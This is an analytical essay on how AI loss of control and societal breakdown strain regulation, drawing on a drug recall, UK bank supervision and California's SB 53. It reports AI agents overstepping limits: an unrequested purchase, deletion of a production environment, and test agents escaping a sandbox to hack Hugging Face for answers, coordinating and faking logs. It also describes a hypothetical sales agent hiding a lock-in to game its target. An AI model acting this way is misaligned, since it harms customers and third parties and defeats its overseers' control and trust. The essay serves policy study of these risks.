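# Whether ordinary regulation still works if humans lose control of AI or society stops functioning

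## What ordinary regulation takes for granted

Regulation is an organised, continuing attempt to change how other people behave to bring about an outcome, such as safe medicines or solvent banks. In its familiar form, a state sets legal rules and backs them with penalties. Governments have begun to regulate the most capable AI systems too, and some of the new texts address the danger that people might lose control of the product itself, which few industries face. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives three examples: California's Senate Bill 53, a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

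Rules like these would matter most in a catastrophe, but a catastrophe could also remove the conditions that make rules work. People might no longer be able to switch the system off, the agency that should step in might learn of the problem too late, or the courts might be shut. An ordinary case in which these conditions were more or less in place shows most clearly how much regulation depends on them.

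### One drug recall, from rule to revision

Regulation is a cycle in which an authority sets a rule, watches for breaches, orders corrections, punishes offenders or makes them compensate victims, and then revises the rule. In *Critical Reflections on Regulation*, the legal scholar Julia Black (2002) describes a simpler version from cybernetics, the study of control systems. Control there means keeping a system within a preferred set of its possible states, which requires setting standards, gathering information and modifying behaviour. If any of these is missing, there is no control. Black hesitates to define regulation this way, because a rule would then count as regulation only if it succeeded. But that requirement seems about right as a test of when regulation has stopped working.

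In 2012 a contaminated steroid set off the full cycle. The New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy that mixed its own drugs, sold the steroid to clinics for injection. What it did was already against the rules. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for Massachusetts, in *Former Owner of Defunct New England Compounding Center Resentenced to 14 Years*, the owner, Barry Cadden, authorised shipments before the sterility tests had come back. He also avoided oversight by the federal drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by claiming that the firm only filled prescriptions for individual patients, but it sold in bulk, sometimes on fake prescriptions for "Michael Jackson" or "Freddie Mae".

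On 18 September 2012, a clinician alerted the Tennessee Department of Health to a patient with fungal meningitis, diagnosed 46 days after a spinal injection, according to *Multistate Outbreak of Fungal Infection Associated with Injection of Methylprednisolone Acetate Solution* (2012), by the CDC, the US public health agency. The department later told the Senate that as more patients fell ill, no diagnostic test gave a confirmed result until 3 October, 15 days into the investigation.

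The pharmacy and health officials acted before the source of the outbreak was proven. The pharmacy recalled three lots on 26 September and widened the recall on 6 October, according to the timeline in the CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Fungal Meningitis and Other Infections*. On 28 September, the North Carolina Division of Public Health had a CDC list of the three facilities in the state that had received the drug. It contacted all three that day and asked them to set the stock aside and warn every patient who might have had an injection.

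Companies often start recalls themselves, but the FDA can also recommend or request one. The agency assigns each recall to one of three classes according to the danger to patients, and checks whether the company has told its customers and removed the product. TechTarget's *Understanding Pharmaceutical Recalls* explains that the FDA can order a medical device off the market but in general can only ask for the recall of a drug. These requests have force because the FDA is prepared to take legal action. Its staff manual reserves the word "recall" for products against which it would do so, for example by seizing them.

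Smith, Derado and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Estimated Deaths and Illnesses Averted During Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* that the public health response to the outbreak probably reduced the number of injections, cases and deaths. Even so, doctors diagnosed infections in 753 patients across 20 states, and more than 100 people died. A federal judge later sentenced Cadden to 174 months in prison and ordered $82 million in restitution. The firm was bankrupt by then, so a first compensation fund of $100 million drew on its owners and insurers as well, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Plaintiffs will seek additional funds from medical providers and pain clinics*. A bankruptcy court later approved a plan to pay victims and creditors $200 million. According to BioPharma Dive, that included $18 million seized from the founders and the chief pharmacist.

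The outbreak then led to a change in the rules, which moved authority over compounded drugs from state pharmacy boards to the FDA, according to the medical reference work StatPearls. Governments often neglect this last step. Fewer than a third of the member countries of the OECD, a body of mostly wealthy states, systematically require anyone to evaluate rules once they are in force, according to its *Strengthening regulatory quality for people, the planet and prosperity* (2025).

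Lawyers distinguish rules that apply before harm (ex ante) from rules that apply after it (ex post). A requirement to test a drug for sterility before shipping it applies before harm. Cadden's prison sentence and the victims' compensation came from rules that apply after harm. A recall has elements of both, since it starts after the first injuries and is meant to prevent more. Rules that apply after harm also help prevent it, because people take more care when they expect to pay for damage, but this works only if they expect to be around to pay and to have the money.

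### Seven assumptions

The steroid case depended on a good deal being in place. Put generally, regulation of this kind assumes the following.

1. An identifiable person knows the risk and can control it.
2. Harm becomes visible.
3. Authorities can act before the harm spreads.
4. People can physically carry out the authorities' orders.
5. Whoever is at fault survives and can pay.
6. Courts, communications, power and payments work.
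7. People can correct mistakes afterwards.

Some of these assumptions barely held in 2012. The first patient's illness took weeks to come to light, and the firm at fault could not cover the damage by itself. Assumption (7) is about whether society survives its mistakes and learns from them. Nothing corrected the mistake for the people who died, but others could still remove the remaining stock from clinics' cupboards and change the division of powers that had let the firm escape proper oversight. Regulation has always relied heavily on this assumption, since many safety rules exist because of an earlier disaster.

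Black finds similar assumptions in command-and-control regulation, where the state makes legal rules and backs them with sanctions. The model assumes that the state can command, that only the state commands, and that its commands can be effective. Black adds that critics of the model are partly attacking a straw man, and that much regulation happens without formal state authority, through associations and networks that include private bodies. If so, some regulation could continue for a while after the state stopped functioning, though Black was not writing about emergencies.

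### Loss of control and its degrees

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the policy research institute RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The report also urges governments and developers to plan for such incidents.

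Other definitions of loss of control set different thresholds, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them. The EU code of practice refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A shopping assistant that buys something against instructions arguably meets the EU definition but falls far short of the report's.

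Stix and colleagues tried to get past this by examining the disaster scenarios described in 130 works. They sorted the scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way), and arrived at three degrees.

Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. For example, a user asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest option, and it made the purchase without being told to. Operator is an AI agent, a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts without approval of each one. Bounded loss of control causes severe damage that is hard but possible to contain. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people eventually take the systems offline despite the AI's resistance. Strict loss of control causes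 permanent damage that nobody can contain, above all human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. The figure comes from a $1 billion threshold, adjusted for inflation, that the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners set in 2011 for a cyberattack on data to count as a national-level event. Stix and colleagues do not regard deviation as true loss of control, and they warn that none of their boundaries is exact.

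The chart behind the degrees rests on less evidence than it appears to. Of 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 were concrete enough to estimate in dollars, eight of them bounded and four strict. Because the researchers lacked separate data for severity and persistence, they used the same dollar estimate for both. Their chart therefore has no place for an incident that does little damage but that nobody can stop. A regulator would want it to cover such cases, for example an AI agent that has copied itself onto many servers and so far done little harm. The researchers also left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity as too uncertain. The three terms are still useful, but the dollar line should not be given much weight.

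### When society stops working

Societal disruption means that courts, agencies, electricity, communications or payments no longer work well enough for anyone to apply the law. AI, a war or an earthquake may cause it, and it can occur without humans losing control of AI.

Control of AI can also slip while society functions normally. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 incident at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the production environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. This looks like deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues. A bounded loss of control could also cause severe financial damage while the courts and phone networks kept working. Barrett and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI system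 undermines its overseers, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. They note that some researchers expect the process to take years. Society would appear to function normally for most of that time.

A long blackout during a war could close the courts and cut regulators off from the companies they supervise, even if every AI system kept operating as instructed or stopped for lack of electricity. People could also cause such a breakdown with an AI system that stayed under their control throughout, for example by using it to attack a power grid.

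The two failures can happen together, as they do for the locked-out administrators in the bounded scenario, but even then the disruption may be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that severe disruption is not permanent loss as long as people survive and can still preserve or recover enough of civilisation and of their own power to act. This distinguishes the worst kind of societal disruption from strict loss of control, which is irreversible by definition.

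### What law loses at each degree

Deviation mainly strains assumption (1), because the person who deployed the agent may not have known what it would do. In a 2026 paper, RAND researchers list everyday failures such as agents wiping company codebases. They cite a Deloitte survey of firms already adopting AI, in which only one in five claimed a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The rest of the cycle still works. Customers notice an outage, engineers restore the service, and the company can pay and change its procedures.

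Bounded loss of control puts far more of these assumptions in doubt. The developer may be easy to identify but unable to stop the system, in which case the more useful half of assumption (1) fails. Harm may also stay hidden. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when control was lost. Assumption (3) may fail because a capable agent could copy itself across infrastructure faster than investigators can respond. Bollinger and colleagues point out that investigators who work from public sources need hours, days or weeks. Assumption (4) fails if administrators cannot log in to carry out an order to disconnect a system. As for assumption (5), the damage ranges from around a billion dollars to global catastrophe, and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil calls harm "practically non-compensable" when it is so large that no judgment could be brought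 or collected. Assumption (7) still holds because containment remains possible, though it would require sacrifices.

Societal disruption directly undermines assumption (6), and others fail with it. To act quickly in 2012, North Carolina needed a list from a federal agency and a way to reach three clinics on the same day. Without communications, authorities cannot learn of harm or deliver orders, and without payments they cannot collect fines. Assumption (1) may well still hold, because an operator in a data centre might know exactly what is wrong and how to cut the power. A rule would still work if it already set out what the operator should do without asking anyone.

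Strict loss of control eventually removes all seven assumptions. The loss of (7) is decisive because law cannot act at a later stage if nobody is left to bring a case or to learn from it. Existing approaches handle this badly. Bollinger and colleagues argue that risk-based regulation assumes people can foresee the harms, and that governance that adjusts rules over a system's lifetime relies on experience that loss of control may not allow. According to Apollo Research's summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), assurance would have to come in advance, and nobody can simply infer it from an absence of incidents.

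*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same point with a mathematical model from finance. It treats an irreversible act by an AI agent as an instantaneous event that occurs at a constant rate $\Lambda$ as long as the agent has the means to commit it. The probability that the act occurs by time $T$ is then $1 - e^{-\Lambda T}$. At a rate of 1% a year, the probability is about 18% over twenty years. In the model, the only way to lower this probability is to remove the agent's ability to take the action, because monitoring or intervening while the system runs has no effect on it.

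The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that oversight during operation doesn't change the rate. That assumption is debatable, because the rate would presumably change if a human had to approve each dangerous step or if a monitor could block the step in time. The model is therefore a poor argument against supervision as such, but it does show that supervision has to take effect before an act that nobody can undo.

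For strict loss of control, then, the practical question is how to prevent it. The value of anything regulation does after the first harm depends on how well it handles deviation and the bounded cases. The bounded cases also matter for prevention, because Stix and colleagues think it plausible that an event can cascade from one degree into the next, and stopping it early may keep it from becoming permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that a measure that prevents many recoverable catastrophes can leave a higher proportion of unrecoverable ones among those that remain, even while the total risk falls. Researchers have so far put most of their effort into preventing loss of control. Very little work addresses what to do once an AI system is already operating outside human control, according to Gruetzemacher (2026) of the Transformative Futures Institute.

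## UK financial supervision when AI agents make the decisions

Assumption (1), that an identifiable person knows the risk and can control it, can fail even while courts and phone networks still work. British banking is a good test of this assumption because UK rules go unusually far in naming that person.

### A name on every part of the bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to hold senior bankers to account because decisions had gone through committees and no one person seemed to have made them. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which took effect for banks in 2016 and for most other financial firms in 2019. Two authorities enforce it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises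 the soundness of banks.

A bank assigns each key area of its business to a senior manager and asks the regulators to approve the choice. A Statement of Responsibilities records what that manager is responsible for, as Sheldon Mills (2026) explains in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board. Below that level, the bank itself must certify every year that staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

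The manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules in that area. A manager who asked the right questions and acted on the answers has done enough, even if a breach happens.

After the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can fine the manager, publish a censure or ban the manager from the industry. To do so, it must prove that the manager was responsible for the activity at the time and did less to prevent the breach than one could reasonably expect of someone in that position. It can also punish the bank, whether or not any manager was at fault.

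In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which malfunctioned and left many customers unable to reach their money. In 2023 the PRA fined the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the main supplier was ready. TSB itself paid £48.65 million in fines. So even before AI agents arrived, managers were answerable for technology that somebody else had built.

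### An agent that sells too well

Suppose a bank wants to help customers who leave their savings in accounts that pay almost no interest. The aim is reasonable, since UK savers keep about £300 billion in low-interest accounts, according to Mills. The bank buys an AI agent from a software firm, which built it on a general-purpose model from an AI company. Staff tell the agent to move idle savings into better products, and let it write to customers and open accounts for those who agree. After a few weeks, the agent starts mentioning a five-year lock-in only at the very end of its messages, because more people agree that way. Thousands sign up, including some who will need the money next year.

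Nobody at the bank intended this. A human salesperson who did the same would put the bank in breach of the Consumer Duty, the FCA rules that require firms to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers and help them make informed decisions.

The AI company knew some general weaknesses of its model, but not that a bank would use it to sell savings bonds. The software firm adapted the model without knowing everything the AI company had found in testing or exactly what the bank would do. The bank knew the least about the model, although it knew the customers best. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study from Queen Mary University of London, describes such gaps as normal in AI supply chains. Suppliers keep what they know confidential, or they do not realise that they have created a risk. Some risks also arise only when the parts interact. The buried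 lock-in looks like one of these, since it took a persuasive model, software that counts completed sales and a product with a catch. The FCA found a similar problem when it engaged with about 140 firms in 2025. It said the firms found it a "challenge" to assess whether a supplier's AI fits their own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

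Before the launch, the bank could easily have prevented the problem by having a person approve each sale. Afterwards it could still switch the agent off, but only once somebody noticed the problem, and each message looked innocent on its own. Asking the agent for its reasons would not help much because, as Reed and colleagues point out, a language model will offer a plausible explanation that may have no connection with how it reached the decision. The FCA would probably be the last to find out, from complaints or the bank's own report, when the money was already locked up.

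Reed and colleagues argue that this makes oversight after the event a poor tool for managing risk. They add that regulators would learn little from the breach, because an agent's decisions change with circumstances and one failure is weak evidence about whether the same agent, or a similar one, will fail that way again. That seems overstated here, because British supervisors have long seen how sales targets affect human sales pitches, and they could test other banks' agents for the same tactic. The point applies better to less familiar failures.

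The argument about incentives is harder to answer. A bank that monitors its AI agent closely creates a record of what it knew and when, but it could plead ignorance if it hardly monitored the agent. If banks tend to learn of problems too late to prevent harm but early enough for the record to prove fault, they will prefer not to learn of them.

The bank is almost certainly responsible for the sales. UK financial rules set outcomes that firms must achieve, and in principle the reason for a failure does not matter. Regulators in a neighbouring field have already rejected the excuse that a machine made the decision. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and then argued that no human had decided to discriminate. Reed and colleagues recount that the Dutch data protection authority rejected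 this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system is responsible for using its output.

It is less clear whether the senior manager can also be held responsible. The FCA can identify the manager from the Statement of Responsibilities. But the manager may have had the agent tested, got assurances from the software firm and told staff to read a sample of the messages. If nobody could have foreseen the trick, those steps may well have been reasonable, and the FCA would then have no case against the manager. Customers can still get their money back from the bank, but the personal deterrent, which was the main reason for having the regime, is weaker.

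### How much autonomy the regime can take

Mills sorts uses of AI by what the human still does. At the lowest level, the human operates AI as a tool. At the second, human and AI work together, and at the third, the AI recommends and the human decides. Further up, the AI prepares actions and a human approves them. At the top level, which includes the selling agent, the AI acts continuously within agreed limits while a human observes. Mills thinks the Senior Managers regime works as long as the human decides, gets more complicated when the human approves, and comes under real pressure when the human observes.

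Mills expects accountability to stay clear but become harder to exercise, because managers will struggle to show that they had meaningful control. The review also warns that the regulator may be unable to "identify a de facto responsible party". These statements are in slight tension, but both could be true of an AI agent that sells financial products, because a manager may be named as responsible for it and still have controlled very little.

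None of the firms that took part in the review argued for a different model of accountability, but they wanted to know which steps would count as reasonable. Mills hopes that better testing tools and less opaque models will make that easier to decide. Another reason Mills gives for keeping the regime is that a firm racing to adopt AI may come to treat fines as a cost of doing business, which is harder for an individual to do.

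The review excluded wholesale markets, where banks trade with one another, except for their effects on ordinary customers, according to Ropes & Gray's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*. A trading agent might be harder to supervise under the regime than a selling agent, because it could lose a great deal of money and move prices before anyone monitoring it had read the log.

The FCA has since kept to its existing rules. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice, *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they shed little light on what the regulator expects. In November the FCA reminded firms that use agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).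 Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could also come under financial regulation as their systems become able to arrange loans, make payments and invest for consumers. British firms therefore know who will be held responsible, but much less about what they must do to satisfy the regulator.

### Limits in place of foresight

Reed and colleagues trace the difficulty to regulators' expectation that firms will identify a technology's risks, build safeguards, watch for failures and correct them. To do this, someone has to foresee roughly what the system might do, or at least understand afterwards what it did. Otherwise the firm can complete all the paperwork without controlling the system.

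Some of their remedies aim to extend regulation to suppliers. The FCA already requires firms that outsource important functions to obtain certain promises from the supplier, such as to disclose problems that could affect the service and to give the regulator access to data. Suppliers have responded with special contracts for financial firms. AI companies might do the same, though they will resist making promises about their models' behaviour when they cannot predict it. The Treasury can also designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The supplier must then assess itself every year and take part in exercises for handling incidents. Reed and colleagues expect all the major model companies to become candidates for designation once banks depend on them. Some of these companies are foreign, and their governments may object.

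Where the rules require only something like reasonable care, Reed and colleagues would judge an agent's conduct by whether it did at least as well as a human would have done. They want supervision while the system runs, with live access to logs and possibly the power to suspend an agent. In practice this means using AI systems to supervise other AI systems, which Mills also recommends to the FCA. This would address the complaint that oversight comes too late, but it would raise the same problem of who can understand and control the supervising system. Reed and colleagues also suggest that only the staff of the major AI providers may have the expertise to analyse risks across the whole system, and that regulators might therefore require the providers to do it. Microsoft funded the research, which is relevant to this suggestion.

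Their most practical argument is that a firm using agents cannot just review decisions but has to restrict what the system is able to do. A manager could hardly predict that the agent would bury the lock-in at the end of a message, but could predict that a sales agent would find some way to sell too much, and could bar it from products with exit penalties or cap the number of accounts it opens in a day. Such limits are more reliable outside the agent, for instance in the bank's payment system, because training may encourage agents to get round monitors and guardrails that keep them from a goal.

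Assumption (1) then holds in a weaker form. The manager limits the agent's actions without knowing which ones it will take, and the FCA can ask whether those limits were reasonable. This seems the best available reading of "reasonable steps" for an agent that acts alone. However, the limits cost money, and a rival with looser ones may sell more.

### The same change everywhere

A faulty agent at one bank affects that bank's customers, but if most banks run agents on the same few models, those agents could all fail on the same day or all withdraw credit from the same kind of customer. Mills notes that regulators may not see how heavily banks depend on the same models until a failure occurs. According to Reed and colleagues, the House of Commons Treasury Committee has recommended stress tests for AI by the end of 2026.

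Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues looked much further ahead in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them openly, by voting, suing and choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions cannot run without people. A government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its orders, and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and a company needs staff, who can quit.

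As AI comes to do this work better and more cheaply, institutions need people less. Competition pushes each company and state to switch, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. The open forms of control then weaken too, because they relied partly on institutions needing people's cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. Changes in one area also speed up changes in others, for example when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence the law. The result could be a permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI system seizes power or disobeys an order.

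If AI agents made banks' decisions, the Senior Managers regime might still appear to work well, because every part of every bank would have a named manager. But managers and regulators learn much of what they know about wrongdoing from employees who object, leak or resign, and a bank run by agents would have few employees. This would be the passive loss of control that Barrett and colleagues describe, occurring across a whole society.

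The weakest step in the argument is the claim that governments will stop serving people once they no longer need them. Rich democracies spend a great deal on pensioners, who do no paid work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners can vote, and that people won the vote when governments needed them as workers and soldiers. It is hard to know whether such rights would outlast the need that helped to produce them, because no society has tried it.

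Scott Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, also describes the AI boom as a bet that human labour will lose value. But Veitch, a legal scholar, then claims that autonomous AI is entirely outside the law, so applying legal norms to its operations is a category mistake. The Dutch tax case counts against this, because the data protection authority still held the tax authority responsible for the scoring system, even though nobody could punish the system itself.

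### New legal machinery

Law professor Gillian Hadfield argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that AI could disrupt the legal system well before people lose their economic value. To sue someone, you need to know who they are and where to deliver the papers. If an agent makes contracts for days without its user, the other party may know neither. Regulators also lack information about AI models, because most knowledge of what the models can do is inside private companies, and no established science predicts how they will behave. Hadfield concludes that governments need new institutions for making and applying rules, and that adding more rules will not be enough.

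One such institution would be a register of frontier models. Developers would confidentially tell the government about a model's size, training data, testing and known risks, but would not have to meet any standard. Businesses that buy access would have to check that the model is registered, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work, so the government could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration. A register of agents would tie each agent to a person or company that others can sue. Hadfield thinks that agents may eventually have to sue and be sued in their own name, backed by assets or insurance.

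Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, have also proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the required outcomes, for example that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to develop a bioweapon than existing tools do. Competing private firms would turn these outcomes into technical requirements and check that developers meet them. Each firm would need a licence, and would lose it if its methods did not achieve the outcomes.

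In the savings case, the register of models would probably help most. Everybody knew which bank was responsible, but the bank never learned what the AI company knew about its model's weaknesses. The register would give at least some of that information to a public authority. Registration is more limited as an off-switch. It can stop law-abiding businesses from dealing with an agent, but this would not affect an agent that runs on stolen servers and has no law-abiding customers.

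Hadfield concedes that regulatory markets depend on the government's ability to regulate the private regulators. The hope is that officials can judge results even when they cannot judge methods. That sounds right for car accidents or bias in hiring. It is doubtful for a rare catastrophe, because a firm with sound methods and one that has merely been lucky have the same record until the catastrophe happens.

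In the 2025 article *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to refuse to break important laws, even when their users want them to. The law would place duties on agents directly, without giving them rights. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that commit crimes for their owners that human employees would refuse to commit. They are especially concerned about governments, where an official's refusal is sometimes the last check on an unlawful order. Their proposal would restore part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear losing.

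An agent that followed the Consumer Duty would have put the lock-in at the top of the message. But "good outcomes" is a vague standard, and an agent could misapply it thousands of times before anybody noticed. A more basic limit is that the proposal works only as far as developers can get agents to obey anything reliably. It would protect people much better against the owners of obedient agents than against an agent that nobody controls.

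### The case for normal technology

Hadfield dismisses in one sentence the view that AI is a "normal technology" that ordinary legal methods can handle. This view deserves a fuller discussion. The phrase comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, and they compare it with electricity.

Their argument begins with how fast AI will spread. Researchers may improve models quickly, but companies then have to build products, and people and organisations have to change how they work. The last step takes longest, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and production around them. If AI spreads at a similar pace, courts, regulators and insurers will have time to adapt.

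Narayanan and Kapoor also think people will keep control by ordinary means. Engineers already have many ways to keep a powerful but unreliable system in check, such as restricting its access, monitoring it, auditing it and building in fail-safes, and none of these requires perfecting the system's goals first. A growing share of human work would be specifying tasks for AI and supervising the results. Companies have a commercial reason to do this well, since a system they cannot control is a poor product, and regulation can strengthen the incentive where the market is too weak.

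Because forecasts differ so widely, they favour policies that would help under many of them. They call this resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks, which could be improved through stronger cyber defences and better information about incidents, for example. They oppose attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands, arguing that such restrictions are hard to enforce, concentrate power and create single points of failure.

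On this view, the case of the selling agent is an ordinary business failure. The bank limits what the agent can do, compensates its customers and answers to the FCA, much as TSB did after 2018. This is a strong reply to the claim that agents have already made financial regulation obsolete, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a process that is slow by definition. The two sides could agree on how fast AI spreads and still disagree about whether the people who supervise it will keep any real power under competitive pressure. Resilience also relies on assumption (7), that people can correct their mistakes afterwards, so it would do little against strict loss of control.

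British finance in 2026 offers considerable support for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A Bank of England and FCA survey published in November 2024 found that 75% of firms already used AI, but large general-purpose models accounted for only 17% of uses, and most uses were of low importance, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. Those figures are now old, but Mills found in July 2026 that retail firms had begun with specific tasks and mostly kept humans in the loop. Existing payment rules also slow agents down because they assume that a human approves each payment. Mills doubts that full autonomy would fit the current rules or be acceptable to the British public.

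Other evidence from the same review fits less well with the idea that change takes decades. Financial firms made little use of AI agents in earlier years but are now piloting and deploying them. More than 20 frontier models came out while Mills was working on the review, between late 2025 and mid-2026. In a Lloyds survey cited by BCLP, the share of institutions reporting measurable productivity gains from AI had already risen from 32% to 59% in a year. However, piloting an agent is a much smaller change than redesigning a bank.

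The checks on AI that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on also operate mostly inside regulated firms, and customers can bypass them by using general-purpose tools. About 26% of UK adults trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, according to Mills, and few realise that they would have no formal route to compensation. One in five is already open to letting AI make decisions for them. If a chatbot's advice leads somebody to choose a bad pension, there may be no senior manager accountable for it.

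Nothing in this section shows whether gradual disempowerment has begun, because adoption figures do not measure how much institutions still need people. A better sign would be whether human approval changes anything. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who check an AI system's proposals will eventually approve them without scrutiny, which would also undermine the human oversight that EU law requires. Banks could test for this fairly cheaply by slipping deliberately bad proposals into the queue and counting how many the approvers stop.

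## California's incident reporting law and the Hugging Face intrusion

In the savings example, the FCA would probably have learned of the faulty agent from complaints, after customers had locked their money away. Regulators can shorten that delay by requiring companies to report incidents. California has required this for the most capable AI models since January 2026, under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. A state official later said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. The case tests assumptions (2) and (3), that harm becomes visible and that authorities can act before it spreads.

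### Who must report, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report incidents to that office.

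The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to certain crimes, such as murder or theft.

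What a developer has to report is a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), alters them or takes them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
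- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident, so if an agent is about to hurt somebody for the first time, the developer has no duty to warn anyone unless the agent's behaviour falls under the deception rule.

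According to the law firm O'Melveny, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer. For a company that only just counts as large, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report but apparently faces no such penalty.

Developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law's text, as given in the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Cal OES may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, and from January 2027 it must produce an anonymised summary every year.

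To win over opponents, lawmakers made a late change that limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists this among the concessions, along with cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

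### July 2026

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure how well they could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released. The agents got past the restrictions on their test environment and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the test answers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. They carried out more than 17,000 actions there within hours.

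About 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving notes for one another, and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The research nonprofit METR, which investigated the case, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it by itself, and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI took days longer to connect the attack with its own tests. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

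Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. Even a well-drafted reporting duty can do little until the developer knows about an incident, and it is still unclear how long OpenAI took to find out. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August, but OpenAI had limited their review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. An authority entitled to the facts would presumably have started with those questions.

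### The intrusion under each definition

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. This is easy to confirm for three of the four definitions.

The rule on model weights applies only if there is death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either. It also concerns access to a frontier model's weights, whereas these agents were trying to get test answers from another company's servers.

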